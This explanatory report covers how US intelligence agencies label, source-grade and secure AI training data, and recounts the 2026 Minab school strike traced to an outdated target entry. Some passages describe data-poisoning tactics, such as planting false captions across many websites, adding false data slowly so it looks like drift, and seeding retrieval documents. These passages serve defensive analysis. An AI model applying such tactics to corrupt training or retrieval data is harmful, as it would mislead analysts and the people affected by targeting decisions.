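# How intelligence agencies verify and protect the data that feeds their AI

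## How data reaches an intelligence agency's AI models

Intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to find military equipment in satellite images, sort incoming reports, draft analysis and nominate targets. The software that does this is called a model, and it learns patterns from example data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. A model trained on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks can mark the tanks in a new picture. If many of those labels were wrong, or if an adversary influenced which pictures were used, the model can repeat the mistake in every image it processes. Agencies therefore have to check and protect their data before a model learns from it and for as long as the model is in use. Most public evidence about how they do this comes from the United States, where much of the practice is still classified.

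Three US agencies have central roles. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies what it calls foundational intelligence on foreign militaries to commanders, policymakers and the officials who buy weapons. It keeps much of this intelligence in a database called MIDB and is building a successor, MARS. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which includes satellite and aerial imagery and other data tied to a place. It also runs the imagery side of Maven, a Pentagon AI project that began in 2017 and, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, came to the agency in January 2023. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center works on protecting AI systems, including their training data. In May 2025 the center and several partners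 issued joint guidance on AI data, *AI Data Security*.

The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, a name NSA (2026) used in an October press release. Its mission is unchanged, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The new name follows President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", which was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. The center's place inside the NSA may also change. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose future was unclear, Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*.

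### One satellite image, from orbit to analyst

Suppose a satellite photographs an airfield. The satellite may belong to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates US spy satellites, or to a company that sells its pictures to the government. The commercial share of the work is growing. NRO's deputy director announced new commercial contracts in February 2026, according to the office's *Maj. Gen. Povak speaks at NSSA DISC; announces latest commercial contracts* (2026). NGA also increasingly buys data and analytics that it might once have produced itself, its deputy director explained in ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics*. When an agency buys an image, the first part of that image's history has taken place in a company's systems.

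A computer receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, so a person has to label what it shows. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, explained in Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) that a human identifies the object and records it in a form the model can use. On the airfield picture, a labeller might draw a box around each aircraft and enter its type. Labellers also need to mark objects that resemble the target but are something else. Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis, writes in the paper *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that these negative examples often matter as much as the positive ones. A model trained only on bombers has little basis for rejecting an airliner. Some uses also need more detailed labels. Pierson notes that an analyst may only need to know that a vehicle is a tank, while targeting may require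 telling a T-72 from a T-90, two types of Russian tank.

NGA (2024) announced a labelling contract, Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years, and Breaking Defense reported that it went to a startup, Enabled Intelligence. In August 2026 the company brought in a subcontractor, Seekr, to build AI agents that speed up both the labelling and the quality checks, so software will help check the labels used to train other software. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) gives the accuracy standard as 95 percent, which is the company's own figure. If that means 95 of every 100 labels are right, a set of one million labels contains about 50,000 wrong ones even if no adversary has tampered with it.

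The image and its labels then go into storage. NGA (2025) describes one unclassified store that holds 1.4 million licensed images, totalling nearly 200 terabytes. More than 200 users from government, companies and universities can build and train models there. Classified imagery is harder to bring together because it is scattered across organisations and classification levels, Pierson writes, and the restrictions routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain a model. Restrictions that protect the data from adversaries can therefore also delay the correction of an outdated model.

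The next step is training, in which the model produces an answer for each image and software compares that answer with the label. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. This spreads the influence of each image across the parameters, so deleting a bad image from storage after training does not remove its effect on the model.

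Testers then run the model on labelled images that played no part in its training. NSA and its partners advise developers to keep the training and evaluation sets from overlapping, because a model can score well on familiar examples without handling new ones well. Even with separate images, if the same labelling team mistook one aircraft for another in both sets, the test will count the model's mistake as a correct answer. For targeting, Pierson writes, the agency must validate a model's outputs across different sensors, conditions and times, which makes such an error more likely to surface. In 2024 NGA launched a pilot scheme to accredit imagery models. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth told reporters that the pilot would examine how a program develops and tests its models.

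In use, the model processes a new image of the airfield and marks what it finds. These marks, called detections, direct analysts to unusual activity, and Maven's detections also go to several other military systems. NGA's listed aims include better conversion of analysts' recorded observations into labels and more feedback from analysts to models. This should help models improve, but a false detection that a busy analyst accepts could also become a training label.

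### Four ways data feeds a model

The airfield picture reached the model through training, and later pictures did so through use. Agencies also use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a company usually trains on data from across the web and that others then adapt. Data reaches these models by four routes, which are worth distinguishing because an agency that buys such a model controls only some of them.

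| Route | What happens | Does it change the model? | Who controls the data when an agency buys a commercial foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | A developer creates the model's general abilities from a very large dataset | Yes | The company |
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset | Yes | The agency, if it does this step itself |
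| Retrieval | Software looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model as context | No | The agency, for the collections it maintains |
| Live input | The model processes a new image, report or sensor reading | No | The agency chooses the feed, but an adversary can influence what the sensor records |

The agency gives up control of the data in the first row. Foundation models have reduced the need for large purpose-built sets of labelled images, as Pierson observes, but the agency must now partly trust data that a company gathered and that the agency may never inspect. NSA and its partners warn that inaccurate material can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one. Fine-tuning on excellent data does not reliably undo what the model learned earlier. The agency can ask for assurances about the original data, but these are weaker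 evidence than an inspection would provide.

Retrieval is easier to repair because once an analyst corrects a document, the next answer can draw on the corrected version without retraining. But the answer depends on what the search finds. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that a retrieval system becomes a new point of attack when its documents are stale, poisoned or poorly labelled, or when too many people can change them. Live input is harder to control than the other material the agency handles because an enemy can create misleading input without altering any database, for example by parking a wooden aircraft on an airfield for a camera to record.

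### Authoritative, authentic and true

The US intelligence agencies, known together as the Intelligence Community, have an agreed vocabulary for describing how far they can trust a piece of data. It appears in *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a list of more than 100 terms from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The agencies' chief data officers approved every definition.

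An **authoritative source** is one that people who work with a subject recognise as valid or trusted because they consider its provenance highly reliable or accurate. Under this definition, subject experts validate the data, and data managers keep it current and make sure users receive it. The status is a judgement about the source, so an authoritative source can still contain a false entry.

**Provenance** is the documented origin and history of the data, including who has held it and where. **Lineage** is the part of that history that traces the data's path and each alteration in enough detail for someone to reproduce the result. For the airfield picture, the provenance would identify the satellite and everyone who has held the file. The lineage would record that someone cropped the picture on one date and labelled it on another.

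The lexicon defines **integrity** in two senses. Broadly, it is how far people can trust data because of its history and its compliance with the rules that govern it. More narrowly, for data in transit, it is how far one can verify that no person or program has unexpectedly changed the data. ODNI lists accuracy and timeliness separately. Accuracy is how closely a value describes the real thing at a given moment. Timeliness covers whether a value is the latest version and how long the information took to arrive.

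An invented record shows why the terms have to stay apart. Imagine this entry in an official database: *harbour fuel depot; four storage tanks; in naval use; map position given; entered March 2019.*

- The number of tanks came from an informant, who lied. The informant's report is genuine and nobody has altered it since it arrived, so the figure is authentic yet false.
- The navy did use the depot in 2019. It sold the site to a fishing company in 2022 and nobody updated the entry, which was true when the analyst wrote it and is now out of date.
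- A clerk swapped two digits in the map position. Because this database is the official one, other systems copy the position from it, and the wrong location now appears in all of them. It is official yet wrong.

A check for tampering would pass the whole record. The wrong position would even seem well supported because it appears in five systems, although all five got it from a single typing mistake. Good provenance information would show that the tank count rests on one informant and that the entry dates from 2019, so an analyst would know where to look. Someone would still have to compare the record with fresh evidence to learn what is at the harbour today.

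### Poisoning, honest error and drift

**Data poisoning** is deliberately inserting or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The depot example was not poisoning, because nobody in it set out to corrupt a model. Writers also use the term for documents that an attacker plants where a retrieval system will find them, though these mislead the model without changing it.

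An honest mistake and deliberate poisoning can put the same wrong label on the same picture, but they usually produce different patterns of error. Careless mistakes tend to scatter, so some of them cancel out, while a poisoner can choose every false example to push the model in one direction. The pattern is only a clue, however, because a labelling manual that misidentifies one kind of aircraft will also produce errors that all push the same way.

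**Data drift** is a change over time in the data a model receives, which makes its training less relevant. If an army repaints its vehicles or fits new armour, for example, a model trained on older pictures begins to miss them, even if all its training labels were correct.

NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb for telling drift from attack. Slow, gradual changes in a model's performance suggest drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise the model. The rule is useful only as a first sorting. The same guidance lists a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that would disrupt a model overnight with no attacker involved. A patient attacker could also add false data slowly.

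### The joint AI data guidance

Six bodies from four countries wrote the guidance. The American ones are the NSA's AI Security Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The others are the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote for organisations that already use AI in daily operations: defence contractors, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is advice, and NSA (2025) encouraged these organisations to adopt its practices when announcing it. It is therefore good evidence of what the agencies recommend, but much weaker evidence of what happens inside their own classified systems.

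It covers three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, meaning the outside sources and suppliers that provide the data and how the data is handled afterwards. The second is maliciously modified data, and that chapter also covers accidental faults such as duplicates and missing descriptions. The third is data drift.

The guidance places these risks along six stages in the life of an AI system, which it takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

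1. plan and design
2. collect and process data
3. build and use the model
4. verify and validate
5. deploy and use
6. operate and monitor

Supply-chain risk is present at all six stages. The risk of malicious modification begins at the second, when there is first data to modify, and drift occurs in the last two, when conditions have changed since the model was trained. The stages run more than once. NSA and its partners call for repeating verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and they want that material to meet the same security standards as the original training data. For the airfield model, that would include every correction an analyst sends back.

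## Deciding which sources count as authoritative

Security standards protect whatever data an agency keeps, including any errors. Before an agency secures a database, someone therefore has to decide which database is the authoritative source for a given fact, such as the length of a runway or the home port of a submarine. That means settling who may designate a source, for which facts, on what evidence and for how long. American policy is fairly detailed about evidence but vague about most of the other questions.

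### Who decides, for which facts and for how long

ODNI's lexicon divides responsibility for a dataset among several parties. The originating element is the agency that created or collected the information and is legally responsible for it. A data steward acts on that agency's behalf within an assigned subject area, setting rules for the data and resolving problems with it. A data custodian may collect, tag and process the data but does not take on the originating agency's legal role. The lexicon drops the older term "data owner" because it treats data as an asset of the whole community.

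None of these parties has explicit power to declare a source authoritative. A source gains that status when people who work with the subject recognize it. The main policy on data, ODNI's June 2024 directive *Intelligence Community Data Management*, requires every agency to appoint a chief data officer, plan how it will manage data before collecting it and list its holdings in a shared catalogue. But it names no official to choose between two catalogued sources that disagree.

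Military commands have written more specific rules. Air Combat Command's *Intelligence Data Governance* (2023), a manual for one of the US Air Force's major commands, requires unit commanders to appoint intelligence data stewards in writing and gives a council the final decision when organisations disagree over data definitions and formats. The council can decide that "runway length" means the paved surface in metres, but someone still has to measure a particular runway to establish that it is 2,400 metres long. The U.S. Army's *Army Data Stewardship Roles and Responsibilities (Fiscal Year 2025)* (2026) makes system owners, who operate the databases, responsible for the quality of the data and its descriptive tags, although some of them may know the software better than the subject.

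Outsiders mostly cannot see how well units follow these rules. The University of Virginia's *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026) summarises a study that found unresolved governance problems throughout the life of intelligence data.

Designating a source as authoritative makes most sense for one kind of fact at a time. The lexicon allows this, since an authoritative source may combine several separate ones. For the invented harbour depot, an agency could rely on survey imagery for the position and on a port registry for the ownership, and treat the informant's tank count as a lead. Some questions have no authoritative source. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that provenance and careful curation can ground trust in an AI system that describes current conditions, such as the state of supplies. They help least with predictions and with assessments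 of an enemy's intent, whose truth nobody can know in advance. An agency can designate a source for a brigade's current position, but for a judgement about what its commander will order next month, it can only record who made the judgement, when and why.

The rules are least detailed on how long a source stays authoritative. The lexicon sets no expiry date for authoritative status, and a record can stay official long after it stops being true. Press reports link this failure to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* lists a separate 2020 policy on revising and recalling finished reports. A recall can warn a report's readers, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on the report.

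### Grading a human report

For human sources, armies and intelligence services have long used a two-part grade, often called the Admiralty code. A letter rates the source and a number rates the particular piece of information.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: reliable | 1: confirmed by other independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
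| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The assessor chooses the letter and the number separately, because a source's record doesn't establish whether a particular report is true. A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true. If the informant who lied about the harbour depot's tanks had been accurate for years, B3 would have been a fair grade for that report too. The letter summarises past performance and the number depends on what else the assessor has seen, so a new lie from a trusted source can go undetected.

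The grades F and 6 mean that the assessor has no basis for a judgement, as with a new informant who has no record. If a programmer converts the letters to a scale from one to six, with F at the bottom, every new informant ranks below sources known to be unreliable. The labels are also imprecise. One officer may call a source "usually reliable" after seven good reports in ten, while another requires nineteen in twenty, and the database will show B for both.

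### Sourcing rules for finished analysis

Analysts who write for policymakers follow a different set of rules, the Intelligence Community Directives issued by the Director of National Intelligence. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine tradecraft standards. The first requires analysts to properly describe the quality and credibility of their underlying sources. Relevant factors include a source's access to the information, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. The directive also ties probability words to numbers. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent.

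Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out how to meet the first standard. Each source on which a judgement depends gets a numbered endnote precise enough for a reader to find the original. The endnote should cite the most original usable source, so an analyst who read about an intercept in someone else's summary should cite the intercept. A source descriptor explains what makes the source strong or weak. If the source is a web posting that may change or vanish, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of the whole source base, including which sources meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.

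Both directives date from January 2015; the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* gives 22 January for Directive 206. ODNI has since amended Directive 203, most recently to require annual training for analysts. ODNI's archived official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes both, under a notice that the community's policies are under review. A companion standard from December 2024, 206-01, sets out how to cite public and commercial data and AI services. According to Federal News Network, it also calls on agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

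### What survives in a row of training data

Suppose the informant's report on the depot reads: *A usually reliable source with indirect access, who may wish to exaggerate the navy's strength, reported four storage tanks.* An engineer building a dataset extracts the site's name and the number four. Unless the dataset also has columns for the source's indirect access and possible motive to exaggerate, those details are lost, and the model gives the number the same weight as one an analyst counted from a photograph.

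Adding a column for the grade doesn't affect ordinary training unless the developers use it, for example by weighting errors on well-sourced rows more heavily than errors on doubtful ones, or by including the grade in the input. If they weight the errors, someone has to decide how much more a B should count than a D, because the grading scale doesn't specify this.

Retrieval can preserve more, since the model receives the words of the report. But retrieval software usually cuts long documents into passages and fetches only a few, so it may miss a descriptor in an endnote. Under Directive 206, the descriptor should go in the main text, with the endnote as the fallback. An agency that builds retrieval systems has a new reason to insist on the main text.

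Sourcing requirements also loosen when reports become data. Directive 206 applies to types of analytic product that each agency nominates. Its definition of these products covers databases that an agency's analysts release to outside readers, but would not ordinarily cover a training set that engineers assemble for internal use. Pangea Research explains that, under standard 206-01, internal research holdings and reference databases need good metadata but no formal citations. ODNI does have a technical specification for capturing source citations, partly to make intelligence easier to trace. Agencies can therefore carry sourcing into a database, though a given dataset may not include it.

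ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires agencies to maintain traceability between an AI system's inputs and outputs to the maximum extent practicable. It also orders the intelligence community's chief data officer to set minimum standards for documenting training data. These must at least cover data that someone has estimated to fill gaps, altered to make extra examples, or generated artificially. They need not cover the grade on a genuine human report, so whether that grade survives depends on what the chief data officer adds.

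### Labels as a source of authority

An imagery model learns from labels as well as pictures, so the person who labels the pictures is a source in much the same sense as an informant. Agencies usually don't give labellers a letter grade for reliability, though, as they do informants.

NGA's labellers include contractors working under its labelling contract, Sequoia. Frank Whitworth, NGA's former director, also saw staff with more than 40 years of service as the natural people to keep refining the models (Freedberg, 2025). There are too few of them to label millions of images, so part of running a labelling programme is finding the images that need their experience.

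Disagreement between labellers is one way to find those images. Managers can give the same pictures to two people and count how often they agree, but the raw count misleads when the target is rare. Suppose each of two labellers looks at 1,000 vehicles and marks 100 of them as missile launchers. They agree on 900 vehicles, or 90 percent. Yet two people picking launchers at random at that rate would agree about 82 percent of the time, mostly on vehicles that both left unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

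kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low score reflects real disagreement, since the labellers agree on only 50 launchers and each marked another 50 that the other did not. For boxes drawn around an object, the usual measure divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover.

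A programme can settle a dispute over an image's label by taking the majority view of three labellers or by sending the image to a senior analyst. Majority voting is easy and removes careless slips, but it does not catch errors in the manual all three learned from. It can also hide disagreement. If experts split two to one over a blurred vehicle and the dataset stores only the winning label, the model is trained as if the case were clear. Keeping all three votes takes little extra effort and lets developers treat the image as doubtful.

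The contractor's 95 percent accuracy figure for Sequoia depends on an answer key. The published numbers don't show who writes the key, how often labellers disagree or who settles their disagreements. Readers would learn more about the quality of the labels from those details than from the 95 percent figure.

### The Air Force's golden record

Once an organisation has labels and records it trusts, it can keep one approved copy separate from its other data. The US Air Force is creating a "golden record" of training data, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*. Darek Kitlinski, technology chief for the service's manpower and personnel branch, described a central repository on which different parts of the organisation could run their models. The service would protect it separately from other training data and monitor it for poisoning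 or other changes. Kitlinski works in personnel, so his description is not evidence that the Air Force's intelligence units have adopted the plan.

The approach lets staff compare any working copy with the approved one, but it protects the data only from the day it enters the repository. If a label was already wrong, the error stays in the golden record and passes to every model trained on it. The initial review and an authorised way to correct the record later therefore matter more than they would for an ordinary dataset.

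People also have to use the approved collection. At the same event, Captain Daniel Rogers, the Coast Guard's deputy chief data and AI officer, said that members had uploaded terabytes of data to the commercial version of ChatGPT because the Coast Guard had no in-house tools.

### Two reports or one

A report earns the top credibility grade when other sources confirm it, but the value of that confirmation depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an enemy has moved missiles to a certain base, and then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

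The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 4, which is a 50 percent chance. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 4, which is 80 percent. If the second report merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 50 percent, no matter how many more copies arrive. An analyst who overlooks the copying writes "likely" when the correct term under Directive 203 is "roughly even chance."

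Often the analyst does not know whether the second report is a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that an independent observer would send such a report 80 percent of the time if the missiles were there and 20 percent of the time if they were not. A copy would arrive whether or not the missiles were there. The chance of seeing a second report is then 90 percent if the claim is true (half of 100 plus half of 80) and 60 percent if it is false (half of 100 plus half of 20). The report is one and a half times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 60 percent. Averaging 50 percent, the result for a known copy, and 80 percent, the result for a known independent report, would give 65 percent. That is too high because the arrival of a matching report makes copying more likely.

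Directive 206's preference for the most original source helps here, since two endnotes that lead to the same intercept expose the duplication. It works less well for secret human sources. An endnote may identify a report's originator only by the agency that published it, so if two agencies unknowingly use the same informant, their reports can appear to come from two separate sources.

Two sources with different origins can still be wrong for the same reason, which limits how far they corroborate each other. For example, if satellites owned by different companies photograph the same wooden decoy aircraft, the matching pictures help rule out a camera fault or a forged file, but they do little to show that the aircraft is real.

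### When many websites agree

In their joint AI data guidance, NSA and its partners recommend relying on consensus among websites for data that software gathers from across the web, because lists of trusted sites are improvised and insufficient. They give the example of a developer who accepts a picture and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would have to poison a large number of sites to get a false caption accepted.

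This is a sensible way to make attacks harder, since someone who has taken over a single abandoned website can no longer slip a mislabelled picture into the training set. It is a much weaker test of truth, because websites copy one another all day. If a news agency sends out a photograph with the wrong aircraft named in the caption, hundreds of newspapers may print it in good faith. In the calculation above, all those copies count as one report, so the probability stays at 50 percent however many there are. A state can exploit the rule by planting the same story across a network of sites, since the filter favours repeated claims.

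The rule is also biased against the material that intelligence agencies most want. A filter that requires an image to appear on many sites will keep pictures of a famous bomber but discard the first picture of a new missile launcher if it was posted only on one local forum.

The same guidance recommends removing duplicates from training data because they can skew a model, and warns that near-duplicates, which differ slightly in format or wording, are harder to detect. If a developer counts the sites carrying an item before removing duplicates, the item may qualify only because it was copied. It is better to group the copies, trace each group to its earliest known origin and then count origins. Two photographs of the launcher taken by different people on different days are stronger evidence than a thousand copies of one. Tracing origins takes a lot of resources at web scale, and the guidance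 advises organisations that cannot do the necessary checks not to use such data until some trust infrastructure exists.

### Machine output that returns as fact

AI adds a new way for one source to look like two. Suppose a model wrongly detects a bomber on an airfield, and software records the detection in a database with a place, a date and an aircraft type. A month later, an analyst using another tool finds the entry and takes it as confirmation of the model's original alert. The analyst's report mentions the bomber. An engineer later uses the report to label more images, and the next model learns the mistake. Nobody lied or tampered with anything, but the database entry, the report and the training labels all come from one false detection.

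Directive 505 provides a partial defence by requiring agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This requirement does not apply when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent notification, or to free public AI tools that staff lawfully use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

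The open-source citation standard may help with generative AI tools. Babel Street, which sells intelligence software, reproduces an example in which the analyst records the platform and the exact prompt, a request for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. This record helps trace where a passage came from, but it doesn't verify the citations, and a model can answer such a request with a citation that does not exist.

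NGA has been more public about this than most agencies. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency now puts a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around intelligence that no human has touched. Freedberg reported that the template includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Software fills it in from information included with the product. Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this so they could ask further questions. The agency would not release a picture of the template or its full text.

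The label should keep readers from mistaking a machine's finding for an analyst's judgement. Its effect on databases depends on whether it stays attached to each detection. If it appears only as a border around the finished product, it is lost when someone copies the aircraft type and date into a table. It can also be lost when an analyst glances at a detection and approves it, because the product is then no longer wholly machine-generated, even if the analyst checked nothing. Breaking the chain in the airfield example would require a permanent field in each row naming the model and version that produced it, and a rule that no detection may count as confirmation of itself.

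## Keeping the authoritative record current: the Minab school strike

A database entry can go out of date even if it records its source, as the entry for the hypothetical harbour depot did. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base. It had once belonged to the base, so the entry was probably right when an analyst wrote it, and no adversary had tampered with it.

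### MIDB and the system meant to replace it

A system of record is the database that holds the official version of a set of facts, and other systems should copy that version. The American system of record for foreign militaries is DIA's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It lists units, equipment and installations such as bases, depots and radar sites. Military commands use its entries when they develop targets.

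MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends on manual entry, according to *Обо всем знали* (2026), the Russian state outlet InoSMI's translation of a June article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson. An analyst who notices a new wall in a satellite picture has to find the matching entry and edit it. Recording the wall in another program doesn't change the official entry.

Backlogs build up in places that matter less to planners. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date in the mid-2010s, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, agencies began updating several thousand old entries on the country. This took more than a year, even with satellites collecting new images for the work, according to InoSMI's translation. Iran's navy was another low priority.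 The New York Times (2026) reported that DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

DIA began developing MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, in 2018. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the system it was to replace could not meet current needs. DIA wanted MARS to combine signals, text and imagery, which no single data model could do. GAO mainly criticised DIA for having no comprehensive plan to involve the commands and agencies that would use MARS. Some of them could not tell how their feedback affected the choice of features. ODNI accepted GAO's recommendation to have DIA write such a plan.

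By June 2026 the transition from MIDB to MARS was years behind schedule and MIDB was still in use, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. When Bloomberg asked about the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not directly address it. Even a finished MARS would have helped at Minab only if it had drawn on the tool where an analyst had recorded the change.

### From naval building to school

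Satellite images from 2013 show the future school inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CNN's Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in March that by 2016 a fence separated the building from the base and it had its own entrance (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The New York Times found other signs in the images that the building's use had changed. The watchtowers near it were gone, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

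In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed that the site had become a school. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the analyst recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff checked the site several times in later years but did not correct its entry. At least two databases that analysts use for notes on imagery have never been connected to the official one, according to InoSMI's translation.

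The Los Angeles Times published the same findings, but its article probably isn't a second confirmation. The Decoder's summary of the article includes DIA's reply to Bloomberg, which suggests the newspaper ran Bloomberg's text. CNN provides some separate support. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), one of CNN's sources said a surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings never reached the database.

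Target planners reportedly used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter post that retells a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 satellite image of the school with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the planners' images may already have shown that the site was a school, and someone needed to re-examine them and check whether the military label still fitted. Newer images would have made this clearer, because in December 2025 a satellite recorded dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

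Before the war, planners greatly expanded the lists of potential targets, reportedly adding hundreds of locations within weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had been warned that the intelligence behind proposed targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. The warnings appeared as alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab. CNN's sources said that the commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

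US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, then created coordinates from DIA's data, which labelled the school as a military target. The New York Times explained that intelligence officers are expected to check old DIA data against NGA's imagery, but that this sometimes doesn't happen in the opening days of a war. Bloomberg's investigation found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security, a legal journal, describes a third strike nearby. The Associated Press could not determine the number, according to its reconstruction, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), republished by the radio station 95.5 WSB.

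### The dead and the unpublished findings

Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to nearly 200, including 120 to 168 children. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers. Iranian officials reported at least 165 deaths according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and at least 175 according to The New York Times. Bloomberg's June article put the total at almost 200, including 120 children. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put it at 156, also including 120 children. The Associated Press found no complete list of the victims.

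The Pentagon has not released its findings. As of O'Connor's article of 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, public knowledge of the investigation still came from officials speaking anonymously. They told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. An outside general submitted a report to Centcom in April. In June, President Trump said that he had not read the report and did not think the United States had carried out the strike. Lawmakers demanded the report's publication in July, according to the Reuters article *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

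The delay affects the data as well as the public record. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from DIA, normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered that review by early July, and Centcom had limited the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the usual review. Meanwhile the strikes continued. O'Connor writes that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If other entries had the same fault, the people who could correct them may not have known what the investigators had learned.

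### Explanations for the strike

Most accounts agree that outdated information led to the strike. They disagree about why nobody caught the error, though several of their explanations could be true at once.

Soon after the strike, many people suspected AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, argued that people had made the mistake. The Minab base was a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades and military lawyers examined. Human reviewers would also have looked at it in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither. In March, officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused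 the error.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. His argument is plausible if operators tell the system to search for schools and compare images over time, but a system that only reads the official database would have identified the site as a naval base.

Bloomberg's June report shifts much of the blame from the analysts to the systems they used. Albergotti had written that analysts either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Bloomberg reported that at least one analyst noticed the school and made a note of it, but the note went no further because the tool had no link to the official record. This doesn't explain why later reviewers also missed the school. A Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026,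 which Bloomberg saw, calls for standardised intelligence that everyone involved can exchange without relying on local databases.

CNN's account, which rests on three anonymous sources, is more damaging to the commanders because it means they had reason to doubt the data and used it anyway. Military doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said it was already hard to find people for it in 2017.

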